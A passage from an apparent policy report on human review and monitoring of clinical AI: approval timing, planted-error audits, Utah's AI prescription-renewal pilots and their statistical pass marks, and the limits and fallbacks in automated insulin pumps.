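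A simpler option is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's output. Evidence on whether this improves decisions is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which doctors were more accurate when they decided first, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's output first. In the second study, radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds. In the paper's own experiment with 50 pharmacists, trust in the AI fell most when it challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted the pills.

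In a randomized trial of 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's analysis before making their own decision scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, compared with 75% without AI (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on final diagnoses and next steps.

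Even if deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't improve a person's decision, it leaves a record of what they thought independently. The AI's answer has to be independent too, so the software should store it before receiving the clinician's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the software received the clinician's answer before giving its supposedly separate analysis. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

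Hospitals can plant errors among the AI's proposals to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the approval log can't show. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts using a checklist to confirm that staff have had training and that there is a stop button with studying whether people actually detect and override wrong outputs. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors and reject 4% of real proposals, dividing 4% by 40% suggests that about 10% of real proposals are wrong. This estimate is only good if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and the rejections are justified. The hospital also needs a technical block that stops a planted proposal from reaching a patient if a reviewer approves it.

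The same method can show how much checking is enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in company accounts and had an AI model review them. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the original statement, and all of them with nine lookups. This result can't be applied directly to people, but a hospital could similarly vary how much time its pharmacists have to check each proposal.

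Reviewing a random sample of accepted proposals finds real errors rather than planted ones, and takes little staff time. The review comes too late to protect the patients in the sample unless the action is slow or reversible, and it needs many cases to detect rare errors. For most hospitals, the best combination is probably to plant a few errors regularly and to have a second person review a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's proposals. For drugs and other actions that are hard to reverse, it is worth the extra time to have the clinician decide before seeing the AI's proposal.

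### When approval helps and when it shifts blame

Approval is most useful when the reviewer has information the system lacks. Some doctors who overrode the kidney-disease alert commented that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug. In Everett and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the written case contained all the information available to either the clinician or the AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, and adding a clinician did not measurably improve that score.

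The reviewer also needs enough time to use that knowledge, and the power to refuse. The Shanghai pharmacists had 30 seconds, and the doctor could overrule them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't in practice exercise independent judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within their organisation to do so. Protection matters because a nurse who holds up a busy ward by rejecting proposals may face pressure to stop.

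Human review becomes less useful as the system makes fewer mistakes. Suppose 1% of proposals are wrong and reviewers perform like the pharmacists who saw the AI's advice but not its confidence, catching 77% of wrong proposals and rejecting 0.8% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would stop about eight wrong actions and eight correct ones. Review is still worthwhile if taking a wrong action does much more harm than missing a correct one, but not if the harms are similar.

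When the reviewing clinician has no extra information, no time or no authority, approval mainly shifts blame to them for errors that the design of the approval step made hard to catch. The AI's maker can say that a clinician made the decision, and the hospital can point to the signature. The clinician may also lose the skill needed to catch such errors.

Defenders of approval regard it as a legal and ethical minimum. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. A named clinician can explain the decision to the patient and can refuse it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues on practical grounds that people have to supervise a flexible AI agent while it runs, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions it might take. Review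 can also prevent many errors. *For the record* cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Defenders of human approval are right that someone has to be accountable, and a hospital may have to keep the approval step whatever its effect on safety. But requiring review doesn't make it effective, so unless the hospital has measured how many errors its reviewers catch, it should judge the system's safety as if nobody were checking.

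## Deciding when case-by-case review can end

Reviewing every action takes staff time that the system was supposed to save, so someone eventually has to decide whether to stop. Utah has made this decision unusually public. It lets companies renew prescriptions with AI under contracts that set how many cases physicians must review first, and it publishes the contracts and some of the results.

### What the Utah contracts require

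Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time to see how its product performs. The agency that regulates the field has to agree, which for prescriptions is the Division of Professional Licensing. Doctronic, whose website offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors, signed the first clinical contract in October 2025 for 12 months. Prescription renewals began in January 2026. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

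The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests, and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

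For the first 250 patients, the software runs in approval mode, so a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says physicians check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the contract requires them to review every case. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The signed contract had no such rule, although the state later adopted a similar one.

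The contract requires Doctronic to report concordance, the share of requests the AI approves, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. But nobody set a pass mark for any of these measures in advance, so they aren't yet criteria for advancement. The state could still stop a poor system from advancing, because it can end the contract at any time and for any reason.

A later contract with Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, does have pass marks, according to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce. The software also has hard stops, conditions that always send the patient to a clinician, including pregnancy, suicidal thoughts and signs of mania. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a third set of terms for its newest pilots, in which AI also starts treatment.

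| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Pilots that start treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Pass mark | None | Over 98% concordance | At least 95% concordance and no missed hard stops, over "hundreds of cases" |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly |
| Pass mark | None | Over 99% concordance | Not given in the summary |
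| Later review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

### The first five months of Doctronic's pilot

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when physicians reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious. The table applies these rates to 100 requests.

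| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 66 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 4 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 2 |
| AI escalates, physician finds this appropriate | 19 |
| AI escalates, physician finds this overcautious | 9 |

The 97% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If a second physician had also objected to 9% of the renewals that the first approved, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in only 83% of cases.

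Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so the percentages are hard to interpret. If the 97% came from 100 renewals, the true rate could plausibly lie between 91% and 99%, whereas 1,000 renewals would narrow the range to about 96% to 98%. The pilot was still in its first phase, which was supposed to cover 250 patients, so the count was probably in the low hundreds.

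The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review of the data, but Fierce Healthcare doesn't name the reviewer or report any findings. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck that officials showed the medical board, lists third-party validation among the planned improvements.

Evidence on patient outcomes is even more limited. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that after about three months it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public, and that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. A third party that deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought they posed little risk to ordinary users.

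### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately in a letter of 20 April. The board had learned of the contract only after the system was live, even though the contract promised to share the results with the board. Its main clinical argument was that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and drug interactions. Patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

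The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, that the board's role was advisory, and that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. It mainly argued that a physician still approved every renewal.

This is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, in which patients have about the same protection as with any online doctor, but it doesn't show that the second phase would be safe. The reply says that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety" but gives no number. The board's argument also has a weakness, because the software's questions do cover side effects and interactions. Data could show whether they cover them well enough.

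Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded part of the board's case. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and adding checks for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company couldn't be liable for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

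In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, argued that concordance alone doesn't show that the tool is safe to use independently. It asked for independently validated evidence before any move to automatic renewal.

The state has also changed the rule for leaving the first phase. According to the office, the software originally qualified after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications has to reach 250 before it can advance, and the office still has to approve the move. The state removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

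### Expansion, and Doctronic's status after October 2026

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots. August AI renews prescriptions, Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it, and Expect Fitness provides assessments and exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that they could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back. Outside evaluators will also review new proposals.

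Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who sits on the state's advisory group, had warned of this kind of growth. Although she considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk, in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* she describes a pattern in which people accept one use of AI and soon find they have allowed much more than they planned. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months. But the acne pilot has tighter limits than Doctronic's. It covers only adults and low-risk creams, and it needs two physicians' approval at first.

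Doctronic's contract expired in late October 2026 unless the company and the state agreed to extend it for another 12 months. Bruce (2026) still covered the pilot on 9 October in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. According to its published answers, the office must decide on any continuation. The answers don't mention an extension, an end to the pilot, or any medication group reaching the second phase.

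### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no harmful error. Let p be the chance that a renewal contains one, and n the number of independent cases. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation, used earlier for chest X-rays, the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 250 cases, the bound is 1.2%, or about 12 harmful errors per 1,000 renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show it. A system that makes a harmful error in 1 of every 500 renewals would still complete 250 renewals without a harmful error 61% of the time.

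Adding the 1,000 renewals that physicians check afterwards lowers the bound to 0.24%, if those contain no harmful errors either. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 cases without a harmful error, which would take 300 days at 100 renewals a day. A single harmful error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 cases.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent, and Utah's new rule makes this less likely. The signed contract counted patients, whereas the amended rule counts prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the software misses that a patient's kidneys are failing, it may get all three renewals wrong. Suppose each patient renews 2.5 drugs on average and errors in the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The number of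 independent cases is then roughly:

250 / (1 + (2.5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 143

The upper bound rises from 1.2% to 2.1%. Counting one renewal per patient would avoid this.

The new rule is clearly better in requiring 250 cases for each medication group. Under the old one, the 250 cases might have included 240 renewals of blood pressure tablets and 10 of blood thinners. Ten cases without an error rule out only an error rate above 26%, yet the blood thinners would have advanced with everything else. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so if the medication groups follow those classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can advance.

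Asking for 30,000 clean cases may seem unfair, because nobody asks it of a doctor. In its memo, the state similarly argues that requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record would hold it to a standard that ordinary care doesn't meet. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills after only a brief look, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

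The software should be compared with ordinary care, but the pilot has no comparison group of patients whose renewals are handled in the usual way and followed up. A fault in the software can also affect every patient with the same drug or condition, whereas a careless doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. It is therefore reasonable to require more cases before ending review where mistakes could do more harm. A bound of 1.2% may be good enough for vitamin tablets, but it isn't for blood thinners, and physicians should keep approving those renewals until there are far more cases.

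### How often a weak system passes

A pass mark doesn't protect patients much if a system can reach it by luck. Legion's first test requires concordance above 98% in 250 requests. Since 98% of 250 is 245, the system needs at least 246 agreements, so it can have at most four disagreements. If q is the true chance of a disagreement, the chance of passing is a sum of binomial probabilities:

P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(250 − k), for k = 0 to 4

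Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 250 cases are disagreements. The second test allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 cases.

| True concordance | Passes first test | Passes second test |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 97% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

A system with a true concordance of 97% should fail, but it has about a 13% chance of passing the first test. If the contract said "at least 98%", five disagreements would be acceptable and that chance would rise to 24%.

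This system would almost certainly fail the second test, but by then its renewals would be going straight to pharmacies. It would reach its tenth disagreement after about 330 renewals on average. If physicians review each renewal within a day or so, the state can stop the system at that point. If they don't start reviewing until all 1,000 are complete, about 30 patients will already have received a renewal that a physician disagrees with.

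The state could make the first test stricter. To be 95% confident that true concordance is above 98%, it could allow at most one disagreement in 250 cases. But then a system with a true concordance of 99% would fail 71% of the time. A larger sample would keep the test as strict while failing fewer of these systems. If the state allowed at most 12 disagreements in 1,000 cases, a system with a true concordance of 98% would pass about 4% of the time, and one with 99% would pass 79% of the time.

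Doctronic's published figures would fail Legion's test. At 91% agreement, 250 renewals would produce about 22 disagreements instead of four, and even the 97% figure is too low. The comparison isn't exact, since Legion handles fewer kinds of drugs and its reviewers may judge differently. The same data would pass the 95% mark for the newest pilots if either physician's agreement were enough, but not if only the first physician's view counted. The contract has to define which figure counts before anyone collects data.

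### Repeated looks at the data

The percentages in the table hold only if the state checks the results once, after the planned number of cases. Companies and regulators usually check more often. Doctronic, for example, reports to the state every month. Frequent checks raise the chance of a false pass only if the system can advance after any single check with good results.

Suppose the state checks Legion's results after every 50 cases and lets the system advance the first time its concordance is above 98%. At the first check, this requires no disagreements at all, and a system with a true concordance of 97% has a 22% chance of passing. If it fails, it is checked again at 100, 150, 200 and 250 cases. Its total chance of passing is 36%, almost three times the 13% it would have with a single check after 250 cases.

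Repeating the whole test has a similar effect. If a company can retest a 97% system on 250 new cases after each failure, the system has a 24% chance of passing within two attempts and a 50% chance within five. The office's rule that missing a benchmark stops the advance is a good one, but the office also needs to say how often a company can try again.

The usual remedy is to plan the looks in advance and make each one harder to pass. If the state wants at most a 5% chance of a false pass over five looks, it can limit the chance to 1% at each look. Checks for harm don't need this correction, and the state should be free to stop the system whenever it sees a serious error.

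Changing the software during the test also makes the earlier results less useful. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more medications, since physicians found many escalations too cautious. That would help some patients, but the tuned system would approve requests that the old one had left to a physician. The old system's results are little evidence of how well the tuned one would handle those requests, so the count should start again.

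### Why concordance isn't correctness

As with X-ray reports, two reviewers can agree on the wrong answer. Suppose that each renewal is either right or wrong for the patient, that the AI decides wrongly with probability a and the physician with probability b, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

concordance = (1 − a)(1 − b) + ab

Concordance can't show whether the AI or the physician is more accurate, because the formula gives the same result when their error rates are swapped. It gives 91%, the figure for Doctronic's first reviewers, if the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the physician 7.3%, or the reverse.

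Disagreements between the AI and clinicians can therefore make a good system look bad. Doctronic's proposal cites the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. When experts reviewed the mismatches, they judged the AI better in 36% of them.

In practice, the AI's errors and the physician's aren't independent, which makes matters worse. Utah's physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, both the AI and the physician would approve the renewal and the log would record a success. Automation bias might also have led the physician to accept the AI's recommendation. The state's memo says dispensing records leave out information such as kidney function, blood pressure trends and notes from a hospital that has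 stopped the drug. It recommends encouraging patients to share their medical record or have a free video visit, but not requiring either.

The state also reports in its slides that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions fall within the normal range of medical opinion, but it doesn't show that they are right, because all the reviewers worked from similar information.

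Patient outcomes are the best evidence of correctness, but the pilot is poorly placed to collect them. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic doesn't alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug, although the renewal appears in the Surescripts database. That doctor may therefore not connect a later side effect with a renewal by AI. This makes the absence of reported incidents after three months weak evidence, especially as a renewal can last 90 days. The company could contact a random sample of patients after a month or two and, with their permission, check for hospital visits and new test results.

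### Weighting errors by severity

A single concordance rate counts all errors equally. Suppose system A makes ten errors in 1,000 renewals, and each error is renewing a vitamin that the patient no longer needs. System B makes two errors in 1,000, but one of them is renewing a blood thinner for a patient with signs of internal bleeding. B has the higher concordance, 99.8% against 99.0%, but most patients would prefer A.

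One solution is to give each kind of error a weight and add up the weighted errors. If an unnecessary vitamin counts as 1 and the blood thinner error as 500, A scores 10 and B scores more than 500. The weights are value judgements, so doctors and patients should help set them before the results are known. Doctronic already grades disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and by three months it had reported none above "minor-to-moderate". But the grades don't affect whether the system advances.

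The score should also count wrong refusals, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Physicians thought that about 9% of requests went to a human unnecessarily. This does little harm if those patients see a doctor the same day, but some may stop taking the drug if they have to wait three weeks. The state says it isn't in a hurry to reduce overcaution, which is sensible while a physician is available to take these cases.

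A weighted total isn't enough by itself, because many easy renewals can outweigh a disastrous error. The criterion also needs a separate limit on the worst errors, such as the rule against missed hard stops in Utah's newest pilots. That rule is hard to test on real patients, because perhaps only 20 in 250 will have a condition that should stop the system. Even if the system catches all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of such patients. Testers can add simulated patients. If the software correctly stops for all of 300 varied simulated patients with suicidal thoughts, bleeding and other dangers, its miss rate is probably below 1% for cases like those, although real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly.

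### A better advancement criterion

The table shows a possible criterion for one group of drugs. The numbers are illustrative, and a riskier group would need stricter ones.

| Element | Example for blood pressure tablets |
|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 consecutive requests, one per patient, all on the same version of the software |
| Reference | Two physicians who see the full medical record but not the AI's decision, with a third to settle disagreements |
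| Serious errors | None, which puts the rate below about 0.3% |
| Errors of any kind | At most 12, which puts the rate below 2% |
| Hard stops | The software stops all 300 simulated patients |
| Looks at the data | One, at the end, but anyone can halt the test for harm |
| After a failure | The company fixes the software and the count starts again, with at most one retry |
| Decision | A named person advances, holds or withdraws the system by a fixed date |

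At three minutes per case, the two physicians would spend a total of 100 hours on these reviews, plus the time needed to obtain the records. A company that hopes to renew prescriptions across a state can manage that, but it is harder for a single hospital.

The named owner should have clinical knowledge, the authority to stop the system and no financial interest in its success. In a hospital, this might be a senior pharmacist or the medical director. A committee can advise, but one person has to be reachable whenever something goes wrong, including at weekends. Under Utah's arrangement, a state office with no stake in the company's profit decides when case-by-case review can end, but it relies on data from reviewers the company employs.

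Before the system advances, the owner also needs a rollback plan that explains how to return it to an earlier phase. Doctronic's contract lets the state terminate the pilot but doesn't describe such a return. Under the terms for the newest pilots, by contrast, the company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and the system goes back to full physician review.

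That return protects only future patients. The plan also has to specify how to identify everyone who still has tablets from a renewal the faulty software approved, who will contact them, and how quickly. Some of those patients will need a replacement prescription, because suddenly stopping a heart drug could do more harm than the original error.

The company also has to keep enough physicians available to carry out the plan. If the software issues 500 renewals a day and each review takes three minutes, returning to approval mode would require 25 hours of physicians' time a day. A company that dismissed its reviewers when case-by-case review ended couldn't provide that. It would have to stop renewals and send patients back to their own doctors, whom many had trouble reaching in the first place.

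## Automatic action within limits, with people notified

When a system acts without prior approval, fixed limits on its actions replace much of the reviewer's work. Automated insulin delivery is the most useful example, because people depend on it every day and the FDA publishes reports of its failures.

### How an insulin system works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness, while too little can lead to ketoacidosis, an emergency in which the body can't use glucose for energy. ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, compares five automated systems. One of them is Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care:

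1. A sensor under the skin sends glucose readings to the pump, where a program predicts the user's level 30 minutes ahead.
2. Every five minutes, the program raises or lowers the steady flow of background insulin, aiming for a level between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).
3. If it predicts a level above 180, it can add a correction dose, at most once an hour.
4. If no readings arrive for 20 minutes, the pump returns to a preset background rate. Automation resumes when the readings do.

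The user still enters the carbohydrates in each meal and starts the meal dose. The automatic correction is deliberately small. According to *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, the pump gives 60% of the dose it calculates, so a calculated dose of 3 units becomes 1.8. This reduces the surplus insulin if the prediction was wrong, and the program can add more an hour later if it was right.

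### The parts of a bounded system

The table compares the limits of insulin systems with those of a hypothetical hospital system that lowers the doses of certain drugs when blood tests suggest a patient's kidneys are failing.

| Part | Insulin systems | Invented dose-lowering system |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Change background insulin, add a correction dose | Lower the dose of 12 named drugs, never start or raise one |
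| Limit on size | 60% of the calculated correction | 20% per cut |
| Limit on rate | One correction an hour | One cut per patient per day |
| Automatic expiry | An early pump could suspend insulin for at most two hours | Each cut lapses after 24 hours unless a pharmacist renews it |
| Excluded patients | Under 6 years old, under 25 kg, or on less than 10 units a day | Children and transplant patients |
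| Permitted equipment | Sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this use | The hospital's own laboratory |
| Confidence cut-off | A fixed rate when sensor readings look unreliable | A pharmacist decides when confidence is below 95% |
| Independent stop | The user turns automation off or detaches the pump | A nurse restores the old dose without using the system |
| Fallback state | The preset rate, up to 3 units an hour | The dose a doctor last ordered |

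Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System User Guide* specifies which patients are excluded and explains that Control-IQ needs these minimum values to operate safely. The company's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* describes the cap on the preset rate, and *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* describes the two-hour suspension.

Small actions add up, so limits on single actions aren't enough. Three daily cuts of 20% leave a patient on 51% of the original dose (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The hospital therefore also needs a limit on the total change, such as 30% below the dose a doctor last ordered.

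A limit on the system's total actions across all patients can catch faults that no single case reveals. Suppose the system assesses 1,000 prescriptions a week and cuts the dose in 10% of them, or about 14 a day. If it cuts 28 doses in one day, the most likely explanation is a shared fault, such as a laboratory machine that reports every result too high. If cases arrive independently, a rule that halts the system at 28 cuts in a day would stop it by chance only about once in three years.

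A time limit makes an automatic action safer only if ending the action is safer than continuing it. The early insulin pump could not suspend delivery indefinitely, because a false low glucose reading would then have left the user without insulin. But when a dose reduction expires, a patient with failing kidneys goes back to the full dose. The hypothetical system should therefore alert a pharmacist some hours before each reduction expires.

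### What happens when the data fail

Switching off isn't a safe fallback for someone who needs insulin all day. The five systems ADCES compares handle lost sensor data differently.

| System | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Preset rate after 20 minutes | Stays at the preset rate |
| Omnipod 5 | Fixed rate chosen by the program after 20 minutes | Stays at that rate |
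| MiniMed 780G | Fixed rate chosen by the program, with a request for a finger-prick reading | Preset rate if the user enters no reading in time |
| twiist | Preset rate within 30 minutes, once readings have been missing for 15 | Stays at the preset rate |
| iLet | Continues automation using finger-prick readings that the user enters | Stops delivering insulin after 72 hours |

The first four systems can continue for a long time without attention, though with worse control. The iLet automates the most, including the size of meal doses. Its users program no background rate, so it has no preset rate to fall back on, and they need another way to take insulin. The pump displays recent daily totals, which can help them and their doctors work out injection doses.

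The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires makers of these controllers to show that treatment stays safe when a connection drops or returns, and that the program handles values outside the expected range.

### The evidence from trials

The longest randomised trial of Control-IQ described in *New closed-loop insulin systems* followed 168 people aged 14 or over for six months. The control group also had a sensor and a pump, so the trial tested the automation rather than the equipment. Control-IQ users increased their time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 61% to 71%, or by about 2.4 hours a day, while the control group stayed at 59%. Control-IQ users also spent less time with low glucose than the control group, and everyone completed the study.

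The researchers measured time in range with the same kind of sensor that guided the doses, so a consistent sensor error could have made the result look better than it was. HbA1c, an independent blood measure of average glucose over the previous months, also improved, which makes that explanation unlikely. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) pooled seven randomised trials and found an average gain of 11.75 percentage points in time in range and a fall of 0.38 points in HbA1c. However, the system did not significantly reduce time with low glucose during the day.

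Results in ordinary use are similar. Among more than 9,000 people in Tandem's database, time in range rose by over 10 percentage points within two weeks and stayed at that level for a year. Half of them had automation running at least 94% of the time. The analysis covered only people who used the system for 12 consecutive months, so it leaves out those who stopped using it sooner.

### Failures inside the limits

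An automated system can harm people without breaking any of its limits. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* concerns Abbott sensors whose readings were too low. By January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The harm the FDA describes came from people acting on the false readings, for example by eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. A program that received the same readings would also cut insulin, and a maximum dose would not prevent it from giving too little. Systems therefore need an alarm for insulin delivery that stays low for too long, as well as a cap on high doses.

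In 2025 Tandem found a fault in its insulin pump's calculations. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) records that version 7.9 of the pump software misjudged the glucose trend around a gap in the data if the reading before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL, so the pump could deliver too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to turn off automation and rely on the pump's fallback, a preset rate.

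Automatic insulin dosing also depends on the pump delivering the dose the program sets. According to the FDA's 2026 *Insulin Pump Recall*, some Omnipod tubes had a small tear that let insulin leak out above the skin. The system could issue an alert when glucose stayed high, but sometimes it didn't. The maker, Insulet, had reported 24 serious injuries by May.

Even a safety check can cause harm. Tandem's Mobi insulin pump monitors the motor that makes it vibrate during an alarm. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, some versions falsely detected a failure in this motor and stopped all insulin, which led to four reported serious injuries. A broken vibration motor would have been less dangerous than stopping the insulin, since the pump also sounds its alarms.

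These counts can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the recall notices don't include how many people used the faulty devices or for how long. But only one of the four faults was in the dose calculation, so a hospital that tests only its model's decisions would miss the other three.

### Notice before the action and notice after it

A veto window gives people notice before an action, and the system goes ahead unless someone objects. Its value depends on how quickly they read the notice. Suppose staff read half of all messages within 10 minutes, and a message that is still unread is always equally likely to be read in the next minute. The chance that someone reads it within t minutes is then:

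1 − 0.5^(t/10)

With a two-minute window, there is a 13% chance that someone sees a planned action in time, so the system would carry out 87% of its actions before anyone had seen them. The chance rises to 50% with a 10-minute window and 88% with a half-hour window. A longer window gives more protection but delays the action, unless the action isn't due until later. If the system decides at 18:00 to reduce a dose due at 20:00, the pharmacist has two hours to object.

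Notice after the action suits cases where waiting is dangerous and staff can reverse the result. It protects the patient only if:

time to read the notice + time to undo the action < time until harm

If the system wrongly reduces a painkiller, the nurse can give the missing amount when the pharmacist notices, but insulin can't be taken back once it has been delivered. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement by Italian diabetes societies, warns that Control-IQ can't suspend a dose it has already delivered, so the user has to counteract it by eating sugar. Another system, DBLG1, suggests an amount of carbohydrate when it predicts low glucose within 15 minutes, but this works only if the user is awake and sees the message.

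The notice has to go to someone who can judge the action and reverse it. For a dose cut, that is the pharmacist on duty. The nurse should see the new dose and the reason for it on the drug chart. The notice should include the information an approval screen would show, the time the cut expires, and a button that restores the old dose.

People can't read a notice for every automatic action. An insulin program that adjusts the background rate every five minutes makes up to 288 decisions a day, so it notifies the user only of exceptions, and the user can look up the rest. The dose-lowering system lowers a dose about 14 times a day, which is few enough to send staff a message each time. If it did so 300 times a day, the hospital could send individual messages for the largest reductions and a summary of the others, but staff would see most reductions too late to undo them.

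A message may also never arrive. The FDA (2025) warned diabetes patients after reports that phones had failed to deliver alerts or played them too quietly to hear. The causes included a "do not disturb" setting, new wireless earphones and updates to the phone's operating system. The agency advises patients to check their alert settings at least once a month. Hospital staff who receive alerts on phones could have the same problems, so the log should record when the system sent each message, when the phone displayed it and when a person acknowledged it.

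If nobody acknowledges a notice within, say, 15 minutes, the system can alert a second person. It should also take no further action on that patient. The system in the invented example could then make one 20% dose cut without anyone knowing, but it could not go on to cut the dose by 49% over three days. A test message at the start of each shift would show whether the notification channel works. If the test fails, the system should stop acting, because requests for approval would get lost too.

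### Monitoring a system that changes its own results

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 sources that describe specific ways to monitor clinical AI. Only nine reported testing or using the method in a clinic, and a third of the sources were simulations. Most proposed familiar measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value and gave few reasons for choosing them.

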